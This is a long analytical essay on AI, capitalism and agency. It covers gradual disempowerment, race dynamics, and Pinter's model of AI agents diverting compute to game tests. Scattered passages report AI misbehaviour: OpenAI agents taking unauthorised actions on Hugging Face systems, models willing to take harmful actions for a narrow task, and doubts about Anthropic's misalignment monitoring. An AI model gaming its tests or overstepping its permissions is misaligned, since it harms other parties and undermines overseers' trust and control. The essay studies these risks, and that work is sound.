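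Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay, accepts the comparison of language models to shoggoths but rejects the idea that they will rebel. He argues that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are shoggoths too, because each turns more human knowledge than anyone could grasp into a form people can use. Prices do this, as Hayek described. A bureaucracy sorts people's complicated lives into categories, and an opinion poll condenses a whole country's views into a few numbers. A language model does something similar with what people have written. Each of these systems can also badly harm people, such as workers who lose their jobs when prices change or claimants who fit none of a bureaucracy's categories.

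Farrell says none of them is "capable of making choices on their own behalf", though they do have tendencies that nobody in particular wanted. He compares this to a Ouija board, whose pointer seems to move by itself because several people are pushing it at once. Farrell and Shalizi later developed the idea with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, including in a 2025 article in Science. They call large AI models cultural and social technologies, more like libraries or markets than like minds. They consider it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

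If they are right, the important question is who loses when a system simplifies the world. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with poor grain until the blend barely qualified for the better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how. People whom an AI system turns down for a loan or a benefit may be in the same position. These systems also tend to do best on common cases and worst on rare ones, whereas an experienced official can rethink the rule for a strange case. This view suggests studying how AI changes particular institutions, keeping officials who can overrule it, and giving people a way to challenge its decisions.

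### A catalogue that acts

When Farrell wrote in 2023, language models mostly answered questions. Developers now also train them to complete tasks and connect them to web browsers and other programs. A system asked to repair software tries a fix, reads the error message, and tries something else if the fix failed. It can continue this way through tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

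A system like this takes in information, works towards one goal for the length of the task, finds new routes when something blocks the old one, and acts as a unit. It roughly matches a market on the first of these four tests of agency and does much better on the other three. Like a chess program, it pursues a goal, but it can do so in almost any setting. It can also go wrong as an agent would, in ways that require having a task to pursue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, lists a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among its models' faults.

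Farrell and Shalizi could reply that such a system isn't self-motivated, because it gets its goal from a user. That matters if the question is whether AI will come to resent us, but Musk's strawberry picker also got its goal from somebody else, and the story doesn't require it to have motives of its own. Farrell and Shalizi have a better reply in the research they cite suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason, so their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This affects the remedy, because engineers guard against accidents by limiting what a system can reach and having something else check its work, without needing to know the system's goal.

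People can investigate whether today's models have dangerous goals, but so far they have found the question hard to settle. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The three reviewers, who work at METR, thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

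The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto it but asked only for minor changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Their findings give Farrell and Shalizi some support, since the models of July 2026 probably weren't about to overthrow anyone. But they were held back by their limited ability, which is the protection AI companies are working hardest to remove. If thinking of models as agents were a category error, Anthropic would also have no misalignment to rule out, and its difficulty in doing so would be hard to explain.

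Even if Farrell and Shalizi are right that AI is a social technology, that wouldn't make it safe. Farrell writes that AI won't overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have, and bureaucracies have done terrible harm despite having no intentions of their own. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. People could also lose control of such systems little by little, without any revolt, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

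Shalizi himself notes a difference that makes AI look more dangerous than markets, corporations and states. In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), he writes that these older systems "actually run on human beings", whereas language models take in what human beings have produced. When companies or governments replace their staff with AI, they remove people who might refuse an order, such as a provincial official in China who was expected to report a false harvest.

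### Profit as a cause

A third group of writers takes the danger from AI seriously and holds capitalism partly responsible. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) work on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a growing GDP. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they cite a survey of computer scientists in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and argue that people can hardly expect AI to share human values if the economy that produces it does not. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that AI will make a few people richer and most people poorer, and blames "the capitalist system" rather than AI.

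One weak step in their argument is the claim that developing advanced AI in a growth economy means training it to pursue exponential growth. What a model learns depends on what its developers reward in training, which may be correct code or polite answers. Whether the developer is a charity or a company that cares only about growth, it could train a harmless model or accidentally train a dangerous one.

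The profit motive can still influence a model indirectly. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, points out that popular models flatter their users and answer confidently when they lack evidence. Developers could do more about this, but they choose to train models that please people. If users prefer a chatbot that praises their business plans, a company that makes its chatbot more honest may lose customers.

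Schneier and Sanders want to separate such technical faults from problems of incentives. Suppose a medical practice gives a doctor an AI assistant. She could use the time it saves to listen to her patients longer, or the managers could use the same technology to give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. Schneier and Sanders also note that nothing about AI requires companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. Chinese developers give away smaller and cheaper models, and Swiss public institutions have built one called Apertus, using licensed data, public computers and hydropower.

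They recommend taxes, antitrust enforcement, and giving companies legal duties to people other than their majority shareholders. They oppose pausing AI research, partly because they take China's success as a sign that a pledge to hold back would be futile. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the models' abilities are themselves the problem, since a free model gives everyone the same help with hacking and perhaps soon with biological weapons. The reader has a point, because a tax on OpenAI's profits doesn't limit what someone can do with a model they have already downloaded.

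Sycophancy also shows why technical problems and incentive problems are hard to separate. It is a technical fault that developers have a commercial reason to leave unfixed. The same could be true of more serious kinds of misalignment, if fixing them made a model slower or less useful. Solving them would then require both better engineering and better incentives.

O'Neill and colleagues propose larger changes. They would have AI "satisfice", or meet several minimum standards without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They draw on the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut", in which resource use is high enough to meet everyone's needs and low enough to stay within the planet's limits. They find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI with this goal than from one that maximises GDP. But an AI that took the goal literally could also reach it by reducing the population, since fewer people need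 less. Satisficing removes the incentive to keep increasing a single number, but we would still have to specify exactly what we want.

They also suggest capping the energy and computing power that AI may use, and favouring tools that help people with specific problems over agents that make decisions for them. These limits would reduce the danger whether or not profit is its cause, but it is hard to see why any company or country would accept them while its rivals did not.

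### Fish farms and warheads

Alexander had described this difficulty in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. If every farmer does the same, they all earn nothing again.

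AI companies may face the same choice. Suppose three months of extra safety tests would make a new model much less likely to cause harm. A company that runs the tests may lose customers to rivals that don't, even though all of them would be safer if every company ran them. The heads of several AI companies have called for a slowdown, as one would expect if they felt unable to slow down alone.

The fish farmers compete for profit, but the trap would also work if they competed for anything else. Alexander's examples include arms races, in which countries pay for weapons that none of them would need if the others disarmed. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads to keep up with the United States. If competition itself is the cause, governments would race to build AI too, perhaps with less regard for safety than companies, because they can keep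 their work secret and exempt themselves from their own rules.

This is a serious difficulty for some of the remedies O'Neill and colleagues favour, such as turning the leading AI laboratories into non-profits. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. A non-profit that wants to stay in the race needs money as much as any company does. Apertus avoids the problem because its makers aren't trying to build the world's most capable model. Nationalising the laboratories would end the race between companies within one country, but could leave a race between countries. An international laboratory, which O'Neill and colleagues also suggest, would do more, as long as every country able to build advanced AI on its own agreed to join.

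Capitalism can still make the race worse. Investors supply enormous sums hoping for large returns, and companies can lobby against rules that would slow all of them down equally. The amount of competition also depends on laws and treaties. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though they had very different economies and went on competing in other ways. They needed a limit that bound all of them and a way to notice if somebody broke it. A large training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which other countries can readily detect.

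In 2014, Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was powerful enough to end such traps. For that to work, somebody has to solve the alignment problem first, while the race is still going on.

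## Would the economy still serve people if AI replaced their labour?

Competition could also leave people with little influence over the economy even if no AI system caused a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that today's economy gives people much of what they want largely because it depends on them as workers and consumers. That dependence ends if AI does their work better or more cheaply.

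People steer the economy partly on purpose, through boycotts, strikes and laws, but Kulveit and colleagues think people steer it much more without meaning to. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because somebody pays her for her own work. Hardly anyone notices how much depends on this arrangement, because nobody has lived without it.

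### Following the money

In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending. Consumers can spend more than workers earn because people also live on dividends, pensions and benefits.

Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade produces $100 of goods and services a year. Firms pay $60 in wages and $40 to their owners. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners 40% of theirs, for a total of $70. The other $30 pays for new machines and buildings. Now suppose AI takes over most of the work, output doubles, and wages fall to 10% of output.

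| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $200 |
| Wages | $60 | $20 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $180 |
| Workers' spending | $54 | $18 |
| Owners' spending | $16 | $72 |
| New machines and buildings | $30 | $110 |

Workers now buy 9% of what the economy makes, down from 54%, so firms have much less reason to care what they want. This is true even though the economy looks like it is booming and consumer spending has risen from $70 to $90. More than half of output goes into machines and buildings, many of which may exist to supply other firms.

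Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher version of this future. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or benefits while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, they can't afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If farmers can earn more by leasing their fields for data centres than by growing wheat, they will lease them, and bread will become more expensive even if AI makes films and legal advice almost free.

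Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they left people with other work to do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate, whereas AI may do both. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls such AI "artificial labour", because it does the work of employees but people can own and accumulate it like machinery. When a firm replaces a translator with software, the money she would have earned goes to whoever owns the software.

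Replacing workers with AI can also lead to further replacement. A student who expects AI to translate better than she ever will has little reason to train as a translator. Firms then find fewer translators to hire, which gives them another reason to use AI. The law may add to the incentive, since employers must pay payroll taxes on workers and provide them with a minimum wage and safe conditions, but have no such obligations for software.

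All of this can happen without an agent called capital, because each firm hires whoever does the job most cheaply and each shop stocks what sells. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence without any coordinated attempt to take it. Thinking of capital as an agent has one advantage here: it separates the growth of capital from the welfare of people, which economists may have grown used to seeing rise together. But it also suggests that capital is getting rid of people because it has found a better way to reach its goal. In the example, what happens to people depends on who receives the $180, and governments can change that with a tax or by spreading the ownership of shares.

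### How much of the work can AI do?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of that name in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Although the index covers only work that people can do remotely, and most jobs involve more than a series of separate projects, this is a very fast rise.

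Employment has changed much less. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so part of the decline may have another cause.

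These findings are weaker evidence for or against gradual disempowerment than one might expect. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. A worker's pay depends on both total output and labour's share of it. If ten workers produce $100 and receive 60% of it, each earns $6. If automation raises output to $150 and cuts their share to 50%, each earns $7.50. But if it raises output to $180 and cuts their share to 30%, each earns only $5.40.

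*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the world is still in the first of these situations, so more automation would raise average wages, but also increase inequality because a few people own most of the capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that AI raises wages while lowering labour's share, unless AI can replace workers much more easily than existing estimates suggest. If AI could replace them perfectly, wages would fall. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about that case, and estimates from when AI could do only some of people's work may be a poor guide to it.

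### Capital without people

Some Marxists had already imagined an economy that no longer needs people. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that AI may become part of capitalism's infrastructure, as railways and electricity did. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they disagree with critics who dismiss automation because so many people still clean data and supervise machines behind the scenes. They also disagree with left-accelerationists, who hope to take over the technology. They consider an AI as capable as people in every field, and suggest it might leave humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

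In an interview with Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford compares this to early capitalism in reverse. Capital once drove people off the land and into factories, and it may now gradually push them out of production. He expects people to lose power more than jobs. A lorry driver might keep a job riding with a convoy of automated vehicles, but if the convoy can run without her, she gains nothing by going on strike. The employment figures so far are compatible with this, because people can lose bargaining power while staying employed.

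Kulveit and colleagues take a more favourable view of today's economy than *Inhuman Power* does, but both accounts imply that people have influence partly because others need their work. Dyer-Witheford proposes refusal, including strikes by gig workers and protests by employees of technology companies. If he is right that AI will make employers less dependent on workers, such strikes will work better now than later.

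Marx's theory seems to rule out capital without people. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends the view that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. In Marx's theory, machines only pass on their own cost to the product. If every mill replaced its spinners with machines, competition should push the price of yarn down to that cost and leave no profit. Each owner would still have to automate to keep up with the others, and together they would destroy the source of their profits.

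Kjøsen once asked whether androids could create surplus value, the part of what workers produce that owners keep. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* agrees with him that even sophisticated robots are what Marx called dead labour, past work stored in a machine. *Inhuman Power* is less sure that this will remain true, citing AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as evidence that creativity isn't unique to people.

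Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues, in reply to Wright, that Marx never attributed value to a special creative power in human beings and even mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power". If value comes from the way people organise work and exchange, a machine's intelligence doesn't determine whether it can create surplus value. An AI system that had to sell its services to pay for its own computers would be in something like a worker's position, while a far more intelligent system owned by a company would still be equipment.

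I think companies could still make profits after AI replaced their workers, so no one should take comfort from the idea that profits would disappear. A company that owns the only good lithium mine in a region can sell its lithium for more than it costs to extract, whether people or robots dig it up. If AI makes most work cheap, the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land, energy or computer chips, can still grow rich.

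### Firms that pay nobody

Even the owners might lose out, according to Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. Pueyo, an ecologist, describes a thought experiment in which engineers have learned to give a superintelligence whatever goals they choose, and governments leave markets almost entirely alone. The superintelligence would then do what markets reward, and Pueyo thinks they reward growth above all. Firms grow mostly by reinvesting the earnings they keep:

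retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear on equipment − taxes

Competition favours firms that keep more of their earnings, so it puts pressure on them to cut everything they pay to people. Suppose two automated firms each start with $100 million of capital and earn 20% a year. One pays half its earnings to its owners and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After twenty years, the first has about $670 million and the second has about $3.8 billion.

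Pueyo concludes that firms with no human owners, which might be non-profits or own one another, would eventually replace firms that pay dividends. They would sell mostly to other firms, and the economy would keep growing without benefiting anyone. He calls the position of people who lived off such firms "parasitic", because they would be taking resources from systems more capable than themselves. Parasites in nature often die young, but their species survive by breeding quickly, which shareholders can't do.

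He is less certain that all workers would disappear. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, while computers need increasingly scarce metals, so people might remain cheaper for some simple tasks. He expects firms to pay these workers as little as possible and use AI to get as much work out of them as possible.

The argument is weakest where it moves from firms that pay no dividends to firms that have no owners. If the second firm in the example has shareholders, they own its $3.8 billion and can sell their shares or vote for a dividend. People lose the money only if no person owns the firm, even indirectly, and the law could prevent that. New firms also need money to start, and investors are unlikely to supply it if they will never get anything back. So far, companies that pay dividends have survived alongside companies that don't.

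Pueyo set these restraints aside to see what markets would do without them. He doubts that governments could restore them later, because by then they would depend on the automated firms and wouldn't know how to regulate so much varied software. But he finds a reason for hope, since rich people who realise that they aren't safe either may support change. He wants an economy that doesn't depend on growth, in which customers and governments favour firms with a good social and environmental record.

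### When prices keep AI agents at work

AI agents might also ignore what their owners want. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions that affected systems at another company, Hugging Face. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites this incident and asks whether ordinary market prices would limit such behaviour. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in a personal capacity.

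In his model, each firm has a fixed amount of computing power, and an AI agent decides how to use it. It can put an amount *a* into useful work, such as writing software, and divert an amount *b* to something its owner doesn't want, such as finding ways to pass tests without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its test score. It diverts computing power until the last unit is worth as much in one use as in the other:

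*m* × *γY*/*a* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is the profit the agent expects from one more unit of useful work. *Y* is the firm's output, *γ* measures how much useful AI work contributes to it, and *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after possible disasters. The right side is the gain in the test score from one more diverted unit, where *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on the score and *b*₀ controls how quickly the gain shrinks as the agent diverts more.

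Prices limit how much computing power the agents divert, because useful work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less use for human engineers, so engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, diverting half of all computing power raises the marginal value of useful work by about 74%.

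Shared risk works against this. Pinter assumes that a disaster that hurts every firm becomes more likely as agents divert more computing power in total. The disaster destroys profits, but an agent that has passed its test keeps the credit. In the same example, diverting half of all computing power creates about a 92% chance of a disaster that would destroy 99% of output. Despite the 74% increase, the expected return on useful work then falls to less than a fifth of what it was with no diversion, which gives agents even more reason to chase test scores.

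The example therefore has three equilibria, with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of computing power. The middle one is unstable because small departures from it tend to grow. Agents divert little if they expect others to divert little, but if they expect a disaster they help to cause one, much as depositors do in a bank run.

Pinter chose those numbers to show that such an outcome is possible. To find more plausible ones, he collected twelve assessments from four large language models. With their central estimates, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of computing power, the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and there is only one equilibrium. The models also generated 36 other scenarios, and in two of these the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. The models' estimates don't measure how often AI agents misbehave, and Pinter says the low diversion in his results comes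 mostly from the models' assumptions.

Even where prices work well, they discipline agents to serve profit, which isn't the same as serving people. Pinter also models AI taking over more tasks while the amount of computing power stays fixed. When labour's share falls from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of computing power and output rises by about 5%, but wages fall by about 11%. So AI agents can serve firms better while human workers earn less. In the model, people still own all the firms, so they receive whatever workers lose, but a worker whose pay falls may not be an owner.

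### Owners, taxes and votes

If everyone in the simple economy owned an equal share of its firms, AI would make them all richer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that unless AI systems are misaligned, the people who run leading companies and governments will keep their power. On that view, the danger is that a few people end up in control, rather than nobody. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), expects ownership to stay fairly widespread because people can copy good AI models cheaply. He adds that although an individual has always been almost powerless against everyone else combined, people rarely unite against one person, and he sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so.

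Cowen's last argument is against a claim that Kulveit and colleagues don't make. A tenant can lose her home because other people can pay more, even if landlords don't conspire. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, but a free model is of limited use to someone who can't afford the computers and electricity to run it on a large scale.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that ownership is unlikely to protect anyone for long. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, but manufacturers built the new economy. The comparison is useful, though manufacturers could own what they built and AI systems might not be able to. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes what may happen if they can. Even if AI systems respected human property, both people and AI would accumulate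 capital, and people's share of the total would shrink, though they could still be richer than they are now.

Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got nearly all its money from AI companies could ignore voters and still fund itself. Norway and Saudi Arabia both earn a great deal from oil, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. This suggests that established institutions can survive a large source of income that doesn't depend on most people's work. It doesn't show that they would survive AI replacing nearly all work, since most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes.

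A universal income would also be less secure than wages. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if nobody needed her labour, she would depend entirely on the government continuing to pay.

The law will also decide whether AI systems can hold property. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", an AI-run company that could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Identifiable people would have to own it, and every official action would carry a digital certificate so that a court could trace any harm to a particular company. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software.

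An A-corp would be a much clearer case of an artificial agent than capital. Arbel and colleagues expect its AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others would spend the company's money on their own projects. Companies whose managers misjudged this would run out of money for computing and close. Courts could influence the remaining companies by threatening their assets, even if nobody knew what was happening inside the software.

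Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that automation will produce profits either way, and that without A-corps a few AI developers might get most of them. Governments could tax A-corps heavily, perhaps with less harm than taxing people, since AI may not choose leisure over work. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or limit how large an A-corp may grow. These measures are sensible, but they rely on voters still having power over governments, which Kulveit and colleagues think voters may lose.

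One feature of the proposal could also worsen the problem. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might motivate their AI managers by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals. In the simple economy, this would add customers that might buy things no person would want. Under the current proposal, though, the human owner could refuse, take all the company's assets as dividends and close it down.

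## Does calling capital an agent hide who holds economic power?

Early in 2026 the chief executive of a technology company dismissed 40% of its employees, citing AI, and its share price rose by nearly 25%. *Extinction-level capitalism* describes the dismissals without naming him and predicts that other employers will follow. Someone who thinks of capital as an agent could say that capital had replaced those workers with software. But then no particular person would be responsible for the decision, and there would be nobody for journalists to question or shareholders to remove, as they can a chief executive.

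A defender of the idea could answer that the share price matters more than the chief executive. Investors rewarded the dismissals, which gives other chief executives a reason to copy them, whatever they think of their staff. Postone would call this impersonal domination, but in this case somebody gave an order. The rise in the share price shows that investors liked the order, but not that they would have removed the chief executive for keeping everyone.

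### The danger of blaming persons

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a few individuals for the effects of a whole economic order. In *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism*, Postone traces modern antisemitism to this mistake. He argues that from the late nineteenth century, people who couldn't understand the upheavals of industrial capitalism blamed Jews for them, including economic crises, the rapid growth of cities and the decline of old social classes. In a Nazi poster that Postone describes, a fat British plutocrat threatens Germany from the west and a Bolshevik commissar from the east, while a Jew peers over the edge of the globe and controls both as puppets.

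According to Postone, other racists usually credit their victims with material or sexual power, but antisemites imagined that Jews had a power that was intangible, mobile and present everywhere. Postone points out that value has the same qualities in Marx's theory, and he uses this to explain why the Nazis could attack capitalism while admiring factories. A loan and a steelworks are both capital, but only the loan looks abstract. Someone who recognises only the abstract side as capitalism will see the steelworks as honest production and the banker as a parasite. Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group, concludes from Postone's work that exploitation comes from social structures and not "a conspiracy by secret cabals of evil people".

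Postone's evidence is mainly a similarity between two lists of qualities, and he says he isn't trying to explain why the ideology triumphed in Germany in particular. Some critics on the left think arguments like his make it too easy to dismiss attacks on capitalism as antisemitic. Jewish Voice for Labour's *How attacks on "left antisemitism" have ended up defending capitalism* makes that complaint in its title.

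A critic can name people without falling into a conspiracy theory. A conspiracy theorist chooses culprits for who they are and then blames them for everything, even things that contradict each other, such as plutocracy and communism. But if someone says that a particular board approved dismissals in March, the board's minutes could disprove it.

Calling capital an agent doesn't necessarily protect anyone from conspiracy theories either. Land's invader from the future is foreign and secretly at work behind events that seem unrelated, much like the puppeteer on the poster. Land doesn't identify the invader with any group, but a reader who already believes in a hidden enemy can easily do so. A plain account of how competition forces mill owners to cut costs has no hidden enemy to identify.

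### Would a different boss have done the same?

One way to judge how much power a person has is to ask whether the outcome would change if somebody else were in charge. The person has real power if successors would decide differently. If nearly any successor would make the same decision, the situation explains the outcome, and people who want a different one should look for whoever can change the situation. The test doesn't measure guilt, since a hired killer is still guilty even if his employer would have found someone else.

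Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for the influence of individual managers by following people who changed jobs. They found slightly more than 500 top managers who had worked for at least three years at each of two or more large American firms, about 600 firms in all, between 1969 and 1999. If a firm starts buying other companies when a certain manager arrives, and her next firm does the same, the habit may be hers. Bertrand and Schoar described each decision with an equation of this form:

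policy = firm effect + year effect + measured conditions + manager effect + remainder

The firm effect captures permanent differences between firms, and the measured conditions include a firm's size and profits. Bertrand and Schoar then compared how much of the variation the equation accounted for with and without the manager effects.

| | Without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |
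| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |
| Overhead costs | 46% | 83% |

The average gain was a little over four percentage points. On these figures, managers have distinct styles, but for most decisions the firm and its circumstances matter much more. The figures don't show that replacing a manager would change what a firm does, because firms don't choose their managers at random. A board that has already decided to buy its rivals may hire someone known for buying rivals, and if she turned the job down, it would look for someone similar. Bertrand and Schoar say for this reason that they are not estimating a causal effect.

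Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) later tried to repeat the work in *Revisiting managerial "style"* and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers to periods at firms where they had never worked. These false assignments generally showed as much apparent managerial style as the real ones. This may be because a firm's policies drift over the years, so adding a separate term to the statistical model for almost any run of years will improve its fit, whoever was in charge. Managers may still have their own styles, but an improved fit is poor evidence for them.

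In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided the problem that firms and chief executives choose each other by comparing years within the same firm under the same chief executive. They used hospital records from 1996 to 2012 for the chief executives of 12,753 Danish firms, and compared years in which the chief executive was hospitalised with years in which they were not. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught, a stay of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7% that year. A stay of ten days or more lowered the operating return on assets by one percentage point, or about €100,000 for a firm with €10 million of assets. These losses were more than twice as large as those after other senior managers fell ill, and were larger still in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on skilled staff.

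This is much better evidence that chief executives matter, at least in the small and medium-sized firms in the sample. But a hospital stay removes a boss without putting a different one in the job. The study therefore shows that firms need someone to run them, but provides less evidence about whether it matters who that is.

Deaths come closer to the test, because a firm must replace a chief executive who dies. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) examined how share prices reacted to such deaths. The reactions predicted the firms' later performance, so investors seem to have known which executives were helping. The deaths of old chief executives tended to raise their firms' value, and Jenter and colleagues conclude that many chief executives reduce it. If capital were an agent that chose people to serve its growth, it would be surprising for so many executives who reduced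 their firms' value to stay in their jobs until they died. The finding suggests that executives have room to do as they like, even at shareholders' expense.

None of these studies tests whether a different boss would have stopped pursuing profit. They compare bosses who nearly all pursued it, with more or less skill. A new chief executive may buy fewer companies or borrow less, but one who gave up on profit would soon have to answer to lenders and shareholders. So the result of the replacement test depends on the decision, and it may also depend on the industry. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos offer a theory in which small differences in managers' expertise can produce very different firms when the environment is complex, because managers concentrate on what they already understand. In simpler environments, how managers divide their attention evens out these differences.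 If the theory is right, individuals should matter a great deal in AI, where the technology changes every few months.

### Who could slow AI down?

A few companies control what AI development needs. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest designer of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

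Investment in AI is concentrated too. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI worldwide in 2025, of which $285.9 billion (83%) went to the United States. That was more than 23 times China's total and nearly 50 times Britain's, though these figures exclude government money, which is important in China. The United States also had nearly 5,500 data centres. Companies produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, as universities could no longer afford the computers. *Extinction-level capitalism* cites a Washington Post estimate that spending on AI equipment and buildings would reach $700 billion in 2026. Timcke describes AI infrastructure as close to a global oligopoly, a market that a few sellers control.

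Some of the people who run these companies are very hard to replace. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. He spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality even though many of them complained, much as a mill owner with a local monopoly could spend his profits on houses.

OpenAI's board ran the replacement test in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. His return may show how much he mattered personally, but the employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, and Microsoft had invested billions. Either way, we can identify who had the power to reverse the board's decision.

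The test gives a different answer when the question is whether to race. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. If the heads of four competing developers all want the industry to slow down and it doesn't, replacing one of them with someone more cautious would probably change little, because all four face the same trap as Alexander's fish farmers.

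On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to produce less because such agreements usually raise prices. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows.

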